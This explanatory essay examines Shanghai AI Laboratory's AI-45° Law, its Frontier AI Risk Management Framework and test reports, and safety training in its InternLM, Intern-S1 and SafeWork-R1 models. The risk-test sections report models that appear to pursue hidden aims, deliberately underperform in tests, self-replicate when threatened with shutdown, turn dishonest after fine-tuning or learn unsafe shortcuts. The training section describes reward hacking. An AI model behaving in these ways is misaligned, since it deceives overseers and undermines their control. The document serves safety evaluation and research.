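# Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI-45° Law, its risk framework and the InternLM models

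## The laboratory, its models and the AI-45° Law

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute in China that builds large AI models and publishes them for anyone to download. It also does research on AI safety, and its director, Zhou Bowen, holds that safety has to improve as fast as capability. In July 2024 Zhou named this principle the AI-45° Law, after the diagonal on a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side. Publishing models is somewhat at odds with the laboratory's safety work, because it can't control how safe a model stays once others have downloaded it. Whether the principle can guide such releases depends on exactly what it requires, which is less clear than the diagonal suggests.

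The laboratory dates from July 2020, when Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled it at the city's World AI Conference, according to China Daily's *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020). *Profile*, by the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, counts it among the country's "New R&D Institutes", state-backed laboratories that lead advanced AI development much as large technology companies do in the United States. Zhou became director and chief scientist on 1 April 2024, according to *Bowen Zhou*, his staff page at Tsinghua University, where he is also a professor. He had earlier spent fourteen years at IBM and four at the online retailer JD.com. The laboratory began its InternLM series of language models in 2023, before Zhou became director or proposed his law. *Intern Large Models*, the laboratory's download page, lists InternLM beside Intern-S1, a model for scientific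 work that takes images as well as text, and newer releases such as Atria-Dawn-Preview, which has 753 billion parameters.

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until a model produces useful output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, but may keep the training data private. The European Open Source AI Index's *Intern-S1* entry lists the weights of Intern-S1-Pro as available under Apache-2.0, a permissive licence, and reports no information on the training data. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the weights slightly but can change the model's behaviour a lot. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful answers. Its effects are stored in the same weights as everything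 else the model has learned, so anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model again to make it more or less cautious. The laboratory publishes a fine-tuning toolkit, XTuner, alongside the models.

### What Zhou said in July 2024

Zhou presented the law on 4 July 2024, at the plenary session of the World AI Conference. The fullest record of his argument and the chart he showed is *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* by Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News. Zhou began with people's fears about AI, roughly in order of how much attention each gets: leaked data and breaches of privacy or copyright, forgery and disinformation, bias, lost jobs, and finally the loss of human control shown in films. Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) quotes much of the same list in English. He thought most of these risks were still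 potential, but he reminded the audience that hundreds of scientists and public figures had signed a statement in May 2023 asking governments to treat the risks of AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war.

Zhou traced the worry to an imbalance, which he described as AI developing with a limp. The chart's horizontal axis stood for capability, which was growing exponentially. The vertical axis stood for safety techniques, such as red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weak points), labels, guardrails and evaluations. Zhou called these techniques scattered and fragmented, and said they come late, after the model exists.

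He traced the limp to a difference in investment. Safety research is less systematic than capability research, has a lower concentration of talent, gets less computing power, and gives businesses less reason to fund it. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) quotes him as saying that only 1 percent of investment goes to safety. He did not explain there whose investment he had counted or how, so the figure is best taken to mean "very little".

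These reasons all concern inputs. They make it plausible that safety lags, and they point to a remedy, but they don't measure the lag, since a developer could double its spending on safety and learn nothing useful. Other speakers that week put numbers on the remedy. On 5 July Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise working on AI safety and governance, held a forum at the same conference. Concordia AI (2024) recorded that the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin suggested giving 10 percent of AI research and development to safety, and that Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported giving it a third. Wang Yingchun, deputy director of the laboratory's governance research centre, explained the 45-degree law there as capability and safety advancing together at a ratio of about one to one. An auditor could check a share of spending, but checking a one-to-one ratio would require some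 way of measuring both capability and safety, and Concordia AI's account of Wang's remarks doesn't include one.

As Zhou stated the law in the plenary speech, AI should develop roughly along the 45-degree line over the long term. It may fluctuate in the short term, but it should not stay below the line for long, or above it for long, because that would hold back development and industrial use. The conference organiser's English release, which Barchart (2024) reposted, is even looser: AI should not stay "significantly" off the line.

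The law is unusual in ruling out staying above the line. Most safety principles set a minimum and leave developers free to exceed it, but Zhou's also sets a maximum, so under it a developer can have too much safety for its level of capability. In the same speech, he asked for a body of technology that puts safety first while keeping performance growing over the long run. These goals conflict when safety work slows that growth, and Zhou gave no rule in the speech for deciding which should then take priority.

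### The graph and the ladder

Five months later the laboratory turned the speech into a paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Zhou and the other authors present it as a position paper, meaning that it argues for a view and reports no experiment.

Their graph plots capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A model at a given moment is a point, and a series of models over the years forms a path. Along the 45-degree line, capability and safety increase by equal amounts. The path falls below the line if a developer's models gain capability faster than they gain safety. Yang and colleagues accept that real development won't follow the line exactly and allow deviation within a "defined range", but they don't define the range.

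The graph has two more lines below the diagonal. The yellow line is an early warning that capability is far enough ahead of safety that the developer should strengthen its safeguards before continuing. The red line represents intolerable outcomes, such as an irreversible catastrophe. In ordinary speech a red line is the outcome itself, but on this graph it is a relation between capability and safety. A developer can forbid an outcome, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, without plotting either quantity. The laboratory's later risk framework, written with Concordia AI, takes this more practical approach and defines thresholds for particular dangers.

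The paper adds a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" to describe how safety might keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The name is a tribute to Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who ranked causal understanding on three rungs: noticing that things go together, knowing what happens when one intervenes, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. Yang and colleagues' layers follow the same order.

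Approximate alignment is the bottom layer. It covers the usual methods of safety training, in which developers show a model many examples of answers that people prefer, and the model learns correlations between kinds of request and kinds of reply. If a user asks for the recipe for a poison, a model with approximate alignment refuses because the request resembles others that it learned to refuse, so it may comply if the user phrases the request in an unusual way.

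The intervenable layer adds ways for people to step in. Researchers find and change the mechanism inside the model that produces a dangerous answer, or a monitor stops the answer before it reaches the user. In the poison example, safety no longer depends only on the model recognising the request.

In the reflectable layer, the system examines its own conduct. It predicts what would happen if it gave the recipe, and withholds it because of the consequences. Zhou's speech named value-based training, causal interpretability (tracing which internal causes led to an output) and counterfactual reasoning as techniques for this layer. He also said that in July 2024 the field was mostly at the bottom layer, with some attempts at the middle one, so the reflectable layer was still a research goal.

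The paper then defines five levels of trustworthiness, named for what a system does: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. A system that acts on its own for long stretches, or works alongside people and other systems, has to be reliable in far more ways than one that only takes in information and responds.

Yang and colleagues put InternLM on the lowest level, together with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, two other families of open-weight models. They put OpenAI's o1-preview one level up. The difference appears to be that OpenAI had trained o1-preview to work through a problem at length before answering, which produces reasoning that can be tested for trustworthiness. The InternLM, Llama and Qwen models of that period mostly answered straight away, and their safety came from the methods of the bottom layer.

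The laboratory candidly ranked its own models last. But the ranking also exposes a weakness in the levels, because o1-preview's advantage was largely one of capability. If a model scores higher on trustworthiness by learning to reason, the scale partly measures capability, which safety is supposed to keep pace with, and a laboratory could score higher without making its models harder to misuse. The placement is also two years old. The laboratory has since trained its own reasoning models, including SafeWork-R1, which it built in 2025 to show that safety and capability can improve together.

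### An angle without units

The more basic difficulty is that the paper gives neither axis a unit. The angle of a line on a graph depends on the scales of its axes, which the paper leaves undefined.

The angle depends on the scales used to score safety and capability. Suppose a laboratory's capability score rises from 20 to 40 between two models, and its safety score rises from 20 to 30. Safety has gained 10 points and capability 20, so the slope of the path is 0.5 and its angle is about 27 degrees, well below the 45-degree line. Doubling the safety scale changes the same two models' safety scores to 40 and 60. Safety has then gained 20 points, so the slope is 1, the angle is 45 degrees and the laboratory complies with the law.

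Comparing percentages doesn't solve the problem, because percentages depend on where the scale starts. In the example, capability grew by 100 percent and safety by 50 percent, and doubling the safety scale changes neither figure. But if we subtract 10 from every safety score, 20 and 30 become 10 and 20, and safety has also grown by 100 percent. Ruling out such shifts would require a true zero of safety, like the true zero of mass, and it's hard to say what that would be for a language model.

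*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later position paper from the laboratory with Zhou again among the authors, comes closest to specifying what the axes measure. It plots leading models by capability and safety scores from a public benchmarking site, and finds that GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 all score much higher on capability than on safety. The paper presents this as evidence of the imbalance that Zhou described. It may be evidence, but the comparison has the same flaw as the example above, because a score of 80 on science questions and a score of 60 on attacks share no unit. Choosing milder attacks would close the gap without making any model safer. The trend over time is better evidence. If the tests stay fixed and successive models improve quickly on one set and hardly at all on the other, something is lagging, whatever the scales.

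The best defense of the law is that it is a guiding principle, as Yang and colleagues call it, rather than a measurement. Many useful principles can't be measured, and a picture makes the instruction "don't let safety fall behind" clearer. It may be a mistake to expect the law to have units.

That reply is fair, but it limits what the law can rule out. Taken as a principle, the law can still exclude any course of development whose direction is wrong on every scale. If a new model does better than its predecessor on capability tests but the same or worse on the same safety tests, rescaling the axes cannot bring its path up to 45 degrees. The law also excludes two strategies that some people defend, building the most capable systems first and making them safe afterwards, and stopping capability work indefinitely until safety is solved.

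The AI-45° Law cannot judge the ordinary case, in which a developer reports that both safety and capability scores went up. The diagonal has no units, so it cannot show whether safety rose enough to match the gain in capability. Even a clear step in the wrong direction is hard to condemn, because Zhou allows short-term fluctuation and did not say how long the short term lasts. A developer could describe any single bad release as a dip. To bind anyone, the principle would need named tests, a minimum result on each, and a deadline for ending a dip.

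### How the laboratory has restated the law

Sun and colleagues move partly in that direction. They restate the law as "coevolution", in which safety develops alongside capability, as an immune system does through exposure to disease. They also distinguish the two errors more sharply than the 2024 speech did. They say that staying below the line raises the risk of catastrophe, while staying above it may stall innovation needlessly.

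Their argument has the form of a proof by induction. The developer starts with a system that is verifiably within a safety margin, then designs each upgrade, through simulated attacks, feedback and continual training, so that the upgraded system ends up back within the margin. If every upgrade does this, the system stays safe however capable it becomes. A margin works better than an angle here, because one can check whether a system is inside it without deciding how many points of safety a point of capability is worth. But the argument depends on the upgrade step, and the methods that Sun and colleagues list for it can improve a model's safety without guaranteeing any particular level. They accept that some risks will break through, and when that happens they want the developer to halt the system, redraw the margin and rebuild from a checkpoint that it has verified. A developer can do that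 with a model on its own servers, but it cannot halt copies that other people have downloaded.

The 2025 version also changed the five levels, which are now alignment, intervention, mimetic reflection, evolutionary reflection and verifiable reflection. The first two correspond to the lower layers of the causal ladder. The other three divide the top layer into stages in which a system imitates safe reasoning, then adapts its safeguards through experience, and finally proves mathematically that its guarantees hold. The new levels describe how a system becomes safe, whereas the 2024 levels described what it could do, and this change removes much of the confusion between safety and capability. In follow-up work from the laboratory, *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns part of the programme into a procedure that accepts a safety update only if the model largely keeps its capability.

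Outside the technical papers, the law has mostly served as a slogan. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), a piece from the state news agency's business service, presents the law as already being put into practice. It cites nearly a hundred large models tested on the laboratory's platform and safety training for more than 200 Shanghai companies. Some of this work probably made products safer, but it doesn't show where any model falls relative to the 45° diagonal. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI that acts in the physical world, likewise adopts the law as a long-term principle under which neither capability nor safety persistently outpaces the other.

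At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Zhou offered a different comparison, telling reporters that people used to think of development and safety as a tug-of-war but that he now preferred to compare them to climbing a mountain. Fan and Jiang (2026) report in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* that he said climbers must make sure they are on safe ground with each step up, and can neither ignore danger for the sake of the summit nor stop climbing for the sake of safety. He also compared AI, as a thinking agent in its own right, to a tiger cub that looks sweet when small and may turn on people once it has grown.

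The climbing comparison still calls for both progress and caution, but taken literally it is stricter than the 2024 law, which concerned a long-run average and allowed short dips. A climber with good footing on average can still fall, so the condition now applies to every step. Meeting it doesn't require a common scale for progress and safety, only a way to test each step before taking it and someone with the authority to say that it is unsafe. The same interview also covered whether developers should release their models openly or keep them closed, and an open-weight laboratory cannot reverse a release. Zhou answered that both approaches have value and that companies should choose according to their business model.

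## The risk framework and the tests run under it

The laboratory and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at the World AI Conference in July 2025, a year before Zhou compared AI development to climbing. A developer who follows the Framework tests a model for several severe dangers and places it in a green, yellow or red zone for each. The zone determines what the developer should do next. This avoids the 45-degree line's problem with units, because the developer only has to decide which outcomes are intolerable and check how close the model comes to making one possible.

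The Framework isn't binding, so it can't stop a company from releasing a model that falls in the red zone. Concordia AI, in its *Special Edition* (2025) on the conference, called it a "guideline" for developers of general-purpose models.

### Four kinds of risk and six stages

AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, defines the Framework's four domains of severe risk by where the threat comes from. Misuse risks come from outsiders who exploit a model to do harm. Loss-of-control risks come from a model's own tendency to undermine human control, and include gradual weakening of oversight as well as active resistance. Accident risks come from an operator's mistake or a model's misjudgement in places such as critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off others. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI in a society whose institutions aren't suited to it, even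 if no single model is at fault.

The source of a threat matters because the same harm can need different safeguards. If a hacker uses a model to black out a city, the developer might have prevented it by checking who its customers were. That check would not prevent a blackout that starts when a model running the grid misreads a sensor.

The process has six stages. The developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model (mostly by testing it), evaluates the results against the thresholds, mitigates the risks it finds, and governs all of this through bodies such as risk committees and review boards.

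To set the thresholds, the developer describes each threat in three parts, which the laboratory calls E-T-C analysis. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document, defines these parts. The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which the model runs, including the systems it can reach and the people watching it. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever starts the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a misaligned model. The enabling capability (C) is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen when no extra safeguards are in place. Developers should look hardest for bottleneck capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether the harm can happen.

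From this description the developer defines a red line, which is the unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line, which is a concrete scenario that could lead to it. The two terms have different meanings on the law's graph.

### A cyberattack, stage by stage

Suppose a developer is about to offer a new model through a website and worries that criminals will use it to shut down a hospital, which is a misuse risk. (The hospital is invented, but the tests and zones are the laboratory's.) The environment consists of the model, which runs on the developer's servers and can run code and reach the internet, and a hospital with old software and few security staff. The threat source is a gang with money but little hacking skill. The enabling capability is finding a flaw in the hospital's systems and writing a program that exploits it. This capability is the bottleneck because the gang already has everything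 else it needs.

The developer might set the red line at an attack that shuts down a hospital. The yellow line might be a model that can carry out a realistic attack from start to finish on its own, because a gang with that model would no longer need an expert.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first of its two risk analysis reports, uses two kinds of test for cyberattacks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. This measures separate skills, which gives an idea of how much the model would help a human attacker. In the autonomous-attack test, the model has to go from analysing a weakness to producing a working exploit without guidance.

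A model that stays below the yellow line is in the green zone, and the developer can deploy it routinely while continuing to monitor it. In the yellow zone, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards and control who uses the model and how. In the red zone, the developer has to suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk enough.

A test score measures only a model's capability. Developers have to judge the environment and the threat source, so two careful developers could place the same model in different zones.

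Version 2.0 of the Framework, from July 2026, keeps the six stages and the red and yellow lines. Tse and colleagues describe its tools for the yellow zone as identity checks on customers, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how customers deploy it. The developer in the example could use all three because its model stays on its own servers, but it couldn't rely on any of them if it had published the weights.

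Concordia AI described the first version's red lines as covering seven areas, including deception, self-replication and collusion between AI agents. The red lines in 2.0 cover cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. Much of this change is probably regrouping, since deception and self-replication are both ways for people to lose control of a model, but collusion no longer has its own heading.

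### The tests of July 2025

For its first report, the laboratory tested 18 models from seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Thirteen of the models had downloadable weights. The tests covered seven areas in three of the four domains and left out accident risks.

No model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. In the tests for uncontrolled AI research, the laboratory looked for models that appear to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Most models were also green for self-replication, in which a model copies its own weights and software onto another machine without supervision, and for strategic deception, which included deliberately underperforming in a test. Several reasoning models were yellow in these two areas.

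The results for persuasion were worse, with most models in the yellow zone. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory tested whether models could find errors in lab protocols, what they knew about hazardous substances, and whether they refused to share that knowledge. It could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it thought a stronger claim would need more detailed work on how an attacker would proceed. It did not assign a zone for collusion.

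The persuasion result is awkward for open-weight models in general. More than half of the 18 models, so at least ten, fell into a zone that calls for controlled deployment. Only five of the 18 were proprietary, so at least five of the models in that zone were open-weight models that anyone could already download.

The absence of red-zone models is also limited reassurance, because some of the models tested were weak. On GAIA, a test of everyday tasks that require several steps and tools, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.9 percent and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2 percent. The Llama model is unlikely to be able to run a serious cyberattack, so only the results for the few strongest models are a real test of the red lines. The laboratory itself described even o4-mini as a small model.

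Newer models had gradually lower safety scores than older ones on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. This may be the most useful finding for the AI-45° Law. All 18 models took the same safety tests, and the laboratory had also run capability benchmarks on them, so the trend could show safety lagging behind capability. However, the cyber tests measure how well a model attacks, so a falling safety score there may reflect little more than rising capability.

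### The update of February 2026

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 newer models in five areas. None of these models had been in the first set, and several of the tests were also new, so the two reports' results can't be joined into one trend line. The update includes no new tests on collusion or on biological and chemical risks, although the first report had left the most questions open in biology and chemistry. The 2025 overview of experiments gave a zone for each one, but the new overview doesn't. The required action depends on the zone, so it is harder to tell what a developer should do about a result.

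To test cyber offence, Liu and colleagues first gave the models capture-the-flag challenges in a closed test environment. The models solved easy and moderately hard challenges quickly but failed those that needed long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at changing their approach after an error.

The harder test was PACEbench, the laboratory's own benchmark of simulated attacks, which Liu and colleagues expanded to 32 environments at four levels. At the first level, the model attacks one machine with a known vulnerability. The second mixes vulnerable machines with harmless ones, so the model has to identify the vulnerable ones. The third requires a chain of attacks, each of which makes the next possible. At the fourth, the target has active defences such as a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious traffic to a website. AI45Lab's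 *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, the laboratory's web summary, gives scores for ten of the 13 models on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | One machine | Mixed machines | Chained attack | Defended target | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
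| Doubao-seed-1.8 | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

Every model did worse once harmless machines were mixed in. None completed a full chain of attacks, so the small scores for chained attacks presumably reflect partial progress.

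The text of the web summary also says that every model failed against production-grade defences, but the table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each scoring a third on defended targets. A caption under the table says that only models with reasoning capabilities succeeded against these targets, although the summary classes MiniMax-M2.1 as a standard model. Unless the scores also reflect partial progress, the simplest reading is that three models had some success against defended targets and the other seven had none.

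These cyber results are out of date, because the laboratory tested only models available by the end of January 2026 and developers have released newer ones since.

The persuasion rates look far more alarming, but they are weak evidence about how easily the same models would sway people. Depending on the model, 82.2 to 98.8 percent of attempts to change an opinion succeeded, as did 65 to 94 percent of attempts to manipulate votes. Bigger models weren't reliably more persuasive. AI45Lab counted any shift in the intended direction as a success, however small. In the new test that Liu and colleagues describe, one model persuades another, and language models can be very agreeable.

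In the deception test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included some bad examples. A share of 1 to 5 percent was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. This matters for open-weight models because outsiders often fine-tune them on data that nobody has checked closely.

For uncontrolled AI research, Liu and colleagues studied agents that build up their own memory and tools as they work. Some of these agents learned unsafe shortcuts or reused unsafe tools. The researchers also observed agents running on OpenClaw, a program for autonomous AI agents, as they took part in Moltbook, a social network for such agents. They found no clear decline in safety there. The researchers also added a self-replication scenario in which the model is repeatedly threatened with shutdown.

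### The remedies they tried

Version 1.5 tested ways to reduce risks as well as measuring them. For cyberattacks, Liu and colleagues set two AI agents against each other. A red-team agent looked for weaknesses in a computer system, a blue-team agent repaired them, and the next round started on the repaired system. With the stronger models, the defence succeeded at least 90 percent of the time by the fifth round, and the repairs no longer disrupted the system's service. The competing agents also used about 18 percent fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) than agents that cooperated on the repairs.

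To make models more resistant to persuasion, the researchers trained them on 9,566 records of human behaviour, with added reasoning about how people resist pressure. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train the models to hold their positions and defend them logically. The training reduced the shift in the models' opinions by up to 62.36 percent without harming their general abilities.

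Both methods protect the target of an attack. The first hardens the computer system that a model might break into, and the second makes a model harder to persuade. A hardened hospital network is safer whichever model attackers use, including one they have downloaded and modified. But neither method by itself removes a model's dangerous capabilities, so a model that is harder to persuade would still be just as persuasive to people.

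Remedies aimed at the model's own behavior were less effective. Reducing the share of bad training examples improved honesty only slightly, and reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against the shortcuts they had learned.

### The models missing from both lists

Neither report lists an InternLM or Intern-S1 model among the models tested. Version 1.5 was still the newest round of tests on AI45Lab's *Publications* page in June 2026.

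The laboratory chose no InternLM models for either report, although its stated selection criteria don't rule out its own work. It wanted a range of sizes, a mix of open and proprietary models, different generations of the same family, and both standard and reasoning models. The cut-off dates, 10 July 2025 and 31 January 2026, don't explain the absence, because the laboratory has published InternLM models since 2023. Size doesn't explain it either, as the first report included several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also argue that strong open models now need more risk assessment, because by late 2025 they accounted for about a third of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

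The omission may have a respectable reason, since a laboratory that grades its own models alongside its competitors' invites suspicion, especially if its own do well. But another organisation can do the grading, as Concordia AI, the Framework's co-author, has since done for DeepSeek. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, covers a single model. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome.

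The two reports cover the same tests on open and proprietary models. They found that persuasion was a common problem, while serious cyberattacks were still beyond the models tested. Some of these findings also apply to the laboratory's own models. If a strong open-weight model couldn't complete a chain of attacks, an InternLM model with weaker coding and reasoning skills probably couldn't either.

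That inference works only for risks that depend mainly on capability. Whether a model deceives its users or underperforms on purpose depends heavily on how its developer trained it, so results for Qwen or Claude can't show whether InternLM does either. The lack of direct tests may matter most for Intern-S1, which the laboratory built for scientific work. General-purpose models are poor substitutes for it in tests of hazardous biology and chemistry, where the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models it tested.

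## Safety work in the laboratory's own models

The technical reports on InternLM2 and Intern-S1 describe safety work during training, but most of their tests measure capability and helpfulness. The laboratory did far more safety work on SafeWork-R1, a separate model that it trained in 2025 to apply the AI-45° Law. SafeWork-R1 improved on both safety and capability tests, but the laboratory built it on a model from Alibaba, so its scores don't measure the safety of InternLM or Intern-S1.

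### Releases from 2023 to 2026

The main releases are:

- 2023: the first InternLM models, including one with 7 billion parameters.
- March 2024: InternLM2, with 1.8, 7 or 20 billion parameters.
- August 2025: Intern-S1, with 241 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence.
- 4 February 2026: Intern-S1-Pro, with one trillion parameters, also under Apache 2.0.
- 15 May 2026: Intern-S2-Preview, with 35 billion parameters.
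- August 2026: a version of Intern-S2-Preview with 397 billion parameters.

The dates given for InternLM2, Intern-S1 and the largest Intern-S2-Preview are the dates of their technical reports. The February date comes from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), and the May date from BestHub's *Open‑Source 35B Intern‑S2‑Preview Rivals Trillion‑Parameter Models on Scientific Benchmarks*. The licence for Intern-S1 is on its model card.

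The InternLM2 report came out four months before Zhou's speech, so it could not have cited the law. Intern-S1 is a better test of whether the laboratory applies its own principles, because its report appeared a month after the first version of the Framework.

### Filtering and feedback in InternLM2

*InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of safety work on an InternLM model. About 86 percent of InternLM2's training text came from web pages. The researchers filtered their text using lists of about 13 million unsafe web domains and 36,289 unsafe words. They chose the words cautiously because blocking by word also removes harmless text. They then used two classifiers (small models that sort text) to score the remaining pages for toxicity and pornography, and removed those that failed. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*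 (2025) says that InternLM2 and GPT-4 both used rule-based and model-based filtering.

These filters target offensive material rather than dangerous knowledge. A textbook passage on making a nerve agent is neither abusive nor pornographic, so it would probably pass through them.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 10 million examples of instructions and answers, which they had screened for helpfulness and harmlessness. Next, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the main model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

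The most helpful answer to a risky question may also be the most harmful, so preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Meta handled this in Llama 2 with separate reward models. Cai and colleagues trained a single reward model on up to 2.4 million comparisons and gave it a different written instruction for each kind of request. With these instructions, the same model can grade answers to programming questions as code and answers to risky questions for harmlessness.

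The researchers also made the reward model concentrate on difficult comparisons. If P is the probability that it gives to the answer people preferred, its main training penalty is

L = −(1 − 2 × max(0, P − 0.5))² × log P

When P is 0.9, the squared factor is 0.04, so the comparison hardly affects training. The factor is 0.64 when P is 0.6, and 1 when the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. This keeps the many easy comparisons from outweighing the close ones.

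A model can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward model to score highly without giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking. The researchers therefore ran three rounds of training and looked for reward hacking after each one. Adding 20 to 100 new comparisons was enough to largely stop the reward model from giving high scores to a particular trick. Human annotators also compared answers from different stages of training, which improved the reward model more generally.

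On a public set of harmlessness comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people 73.2 percent of the time with the written instructions and 72.5 percent without them. The instructions helped more on mathematical reasoning, raising accuracy from 72.1 to 77.2 percent. A copy of the *InternLM2-1.8B-Reward* model card gives the reward models' safety scores on another test, RewardBench, as 81.8 to 89.4, with larger models scoring higher.

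All of these scores measure the reward model. A good reward model makes a safe chat model more likely, but checking the chat model's safety still requires giving it harmful requests and seeing how it responds. The report's evaluation chapter covers exams, reasoning, coding, long documents, tool use and conversation quality, but has no section on refusals or dangerous capabilities.

The laboratory also published versions of InternLM2 from before and after the human-feedback stage, along with base versions that hadn't been through either stage of this fine-tuning. Researchers can compare the versions to see what each stage changed. Someone who wants InternLM2 without its safety training can also download an earlier version rather than having to remove the training.

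### Intern-S1 and its successors

Safety has a smaller role in *Intern-S1* (2025), the report on the laboratory's first large science model. The researchers chose answers for the model to learn from using criteria that included safety, accuracy and fluency. Safety was also one of eleven categories of text-only training examples, along with subjects such as mathematics and chemistry. They adjusted the mix of categories to get balanced results on general, multimodal and scientific benchmarks, but those benchmarks might not reveal whether the mix had too few safety examples.

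The laboratory then trained Intern-S1 on more than 1,000 kinds of task. Most had answers that a program or another model could check, but open-ended conversation needed a reward model, POLAR-7B. Some of the conversation prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each prompt, a randomly chosen leading model wrote a reference answer, and POLAR-7B rewarded Intern-S1 for similar responses. Intern-S1 therefore learned some of its caution from the models that wrote these answers.

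Intern-S1 may also have inherited some safety training from Alibaba, because the laboratory built it on Alibaba's Qwen3. It is unclear how much of that training would have survived, since the laboratory then trained the model on another 5 trillion tokens, over half of them scientific. The 35-billion-parameter *Intern-S2-Preview* is also built on an Alibaba model, Qwen3.5.

The Intern-S1 report divides its evaluation into general reasoning and scientific reasoning, with no category for refusals or dangerous capabilities. It presents Intern-S1 as better than the leading proprietary models of the time at planning how to synthesise molecules and at predicting reaction conditions. That is a good reason to check whether the model can help someone make a chemical weapon, although skill with ordinary molecules doesn't mean that it can.

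The later models go further in the same direction. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a model that covers more than 100 specialised tasks and can plan and carry out scientific workflows on its own. The laboratory made this model by enlarging Intern-S1 and training it on 6 trillion more tokens. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the report on the 397-billion-parameter version, adds longer tasks in which the model uses tools repeatedly.

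That report also introduces an add-on called Memory Decoder, which gives the model expertise in a new field without changing its weights. The main model and a separately trained memory each predict the next token, and a small router mixes the two predictions:

final prediction = (1 − λ) × main model + λ × memory

For each token, the router sets λ, a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much the memory influences the output. With a biology memory attached, the average score on a set of biology tasks rose from 56.92 to 60.32. The design protects the main model's general abilities but doesn't guarantee that the model's refusals still work. If λ is close to 1, the output depends almost entirely on the memory, which may never have learned to refuse, and a safety test of the main model alone wouldn't reveal this.

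The introductions to the Intern-S1, Intern-S1-Pro and Intern-S2-Preview reports describe each model's purpose. None mentions the AI-45° Law or places its model in a green, yellow or red zone.

### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

The full title of *SafeWork-R1* (2025) includes the AI-45° Law. The model starts from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters that takes images as well as text. The laboratory trained SafeWork-R1 with a four-stage method it calls SafeLadder.

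The laboratory first trains the model on examples of long, step-by-step reasoning, many of which came from more capable models. It then uses reinforcement learning, at first on general tasks alone and later on general tasks, safety and human values together. The laboratory chose this order because it had noticed that models tend to lose the effects of safety training when they are later trained on harder tasks.

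The third stage rewards shorter reasoning. Reasoning models often write something harmful while thinking about a dangerous request, even if they end with a safe answer, and shorter reasoning gives them fewer chances to do so. In the last stage, the model learns to search for information and to report how confident it is. This reduced the share of answers that were wrong but confident from 43 to 8 percent across four sets of questions.

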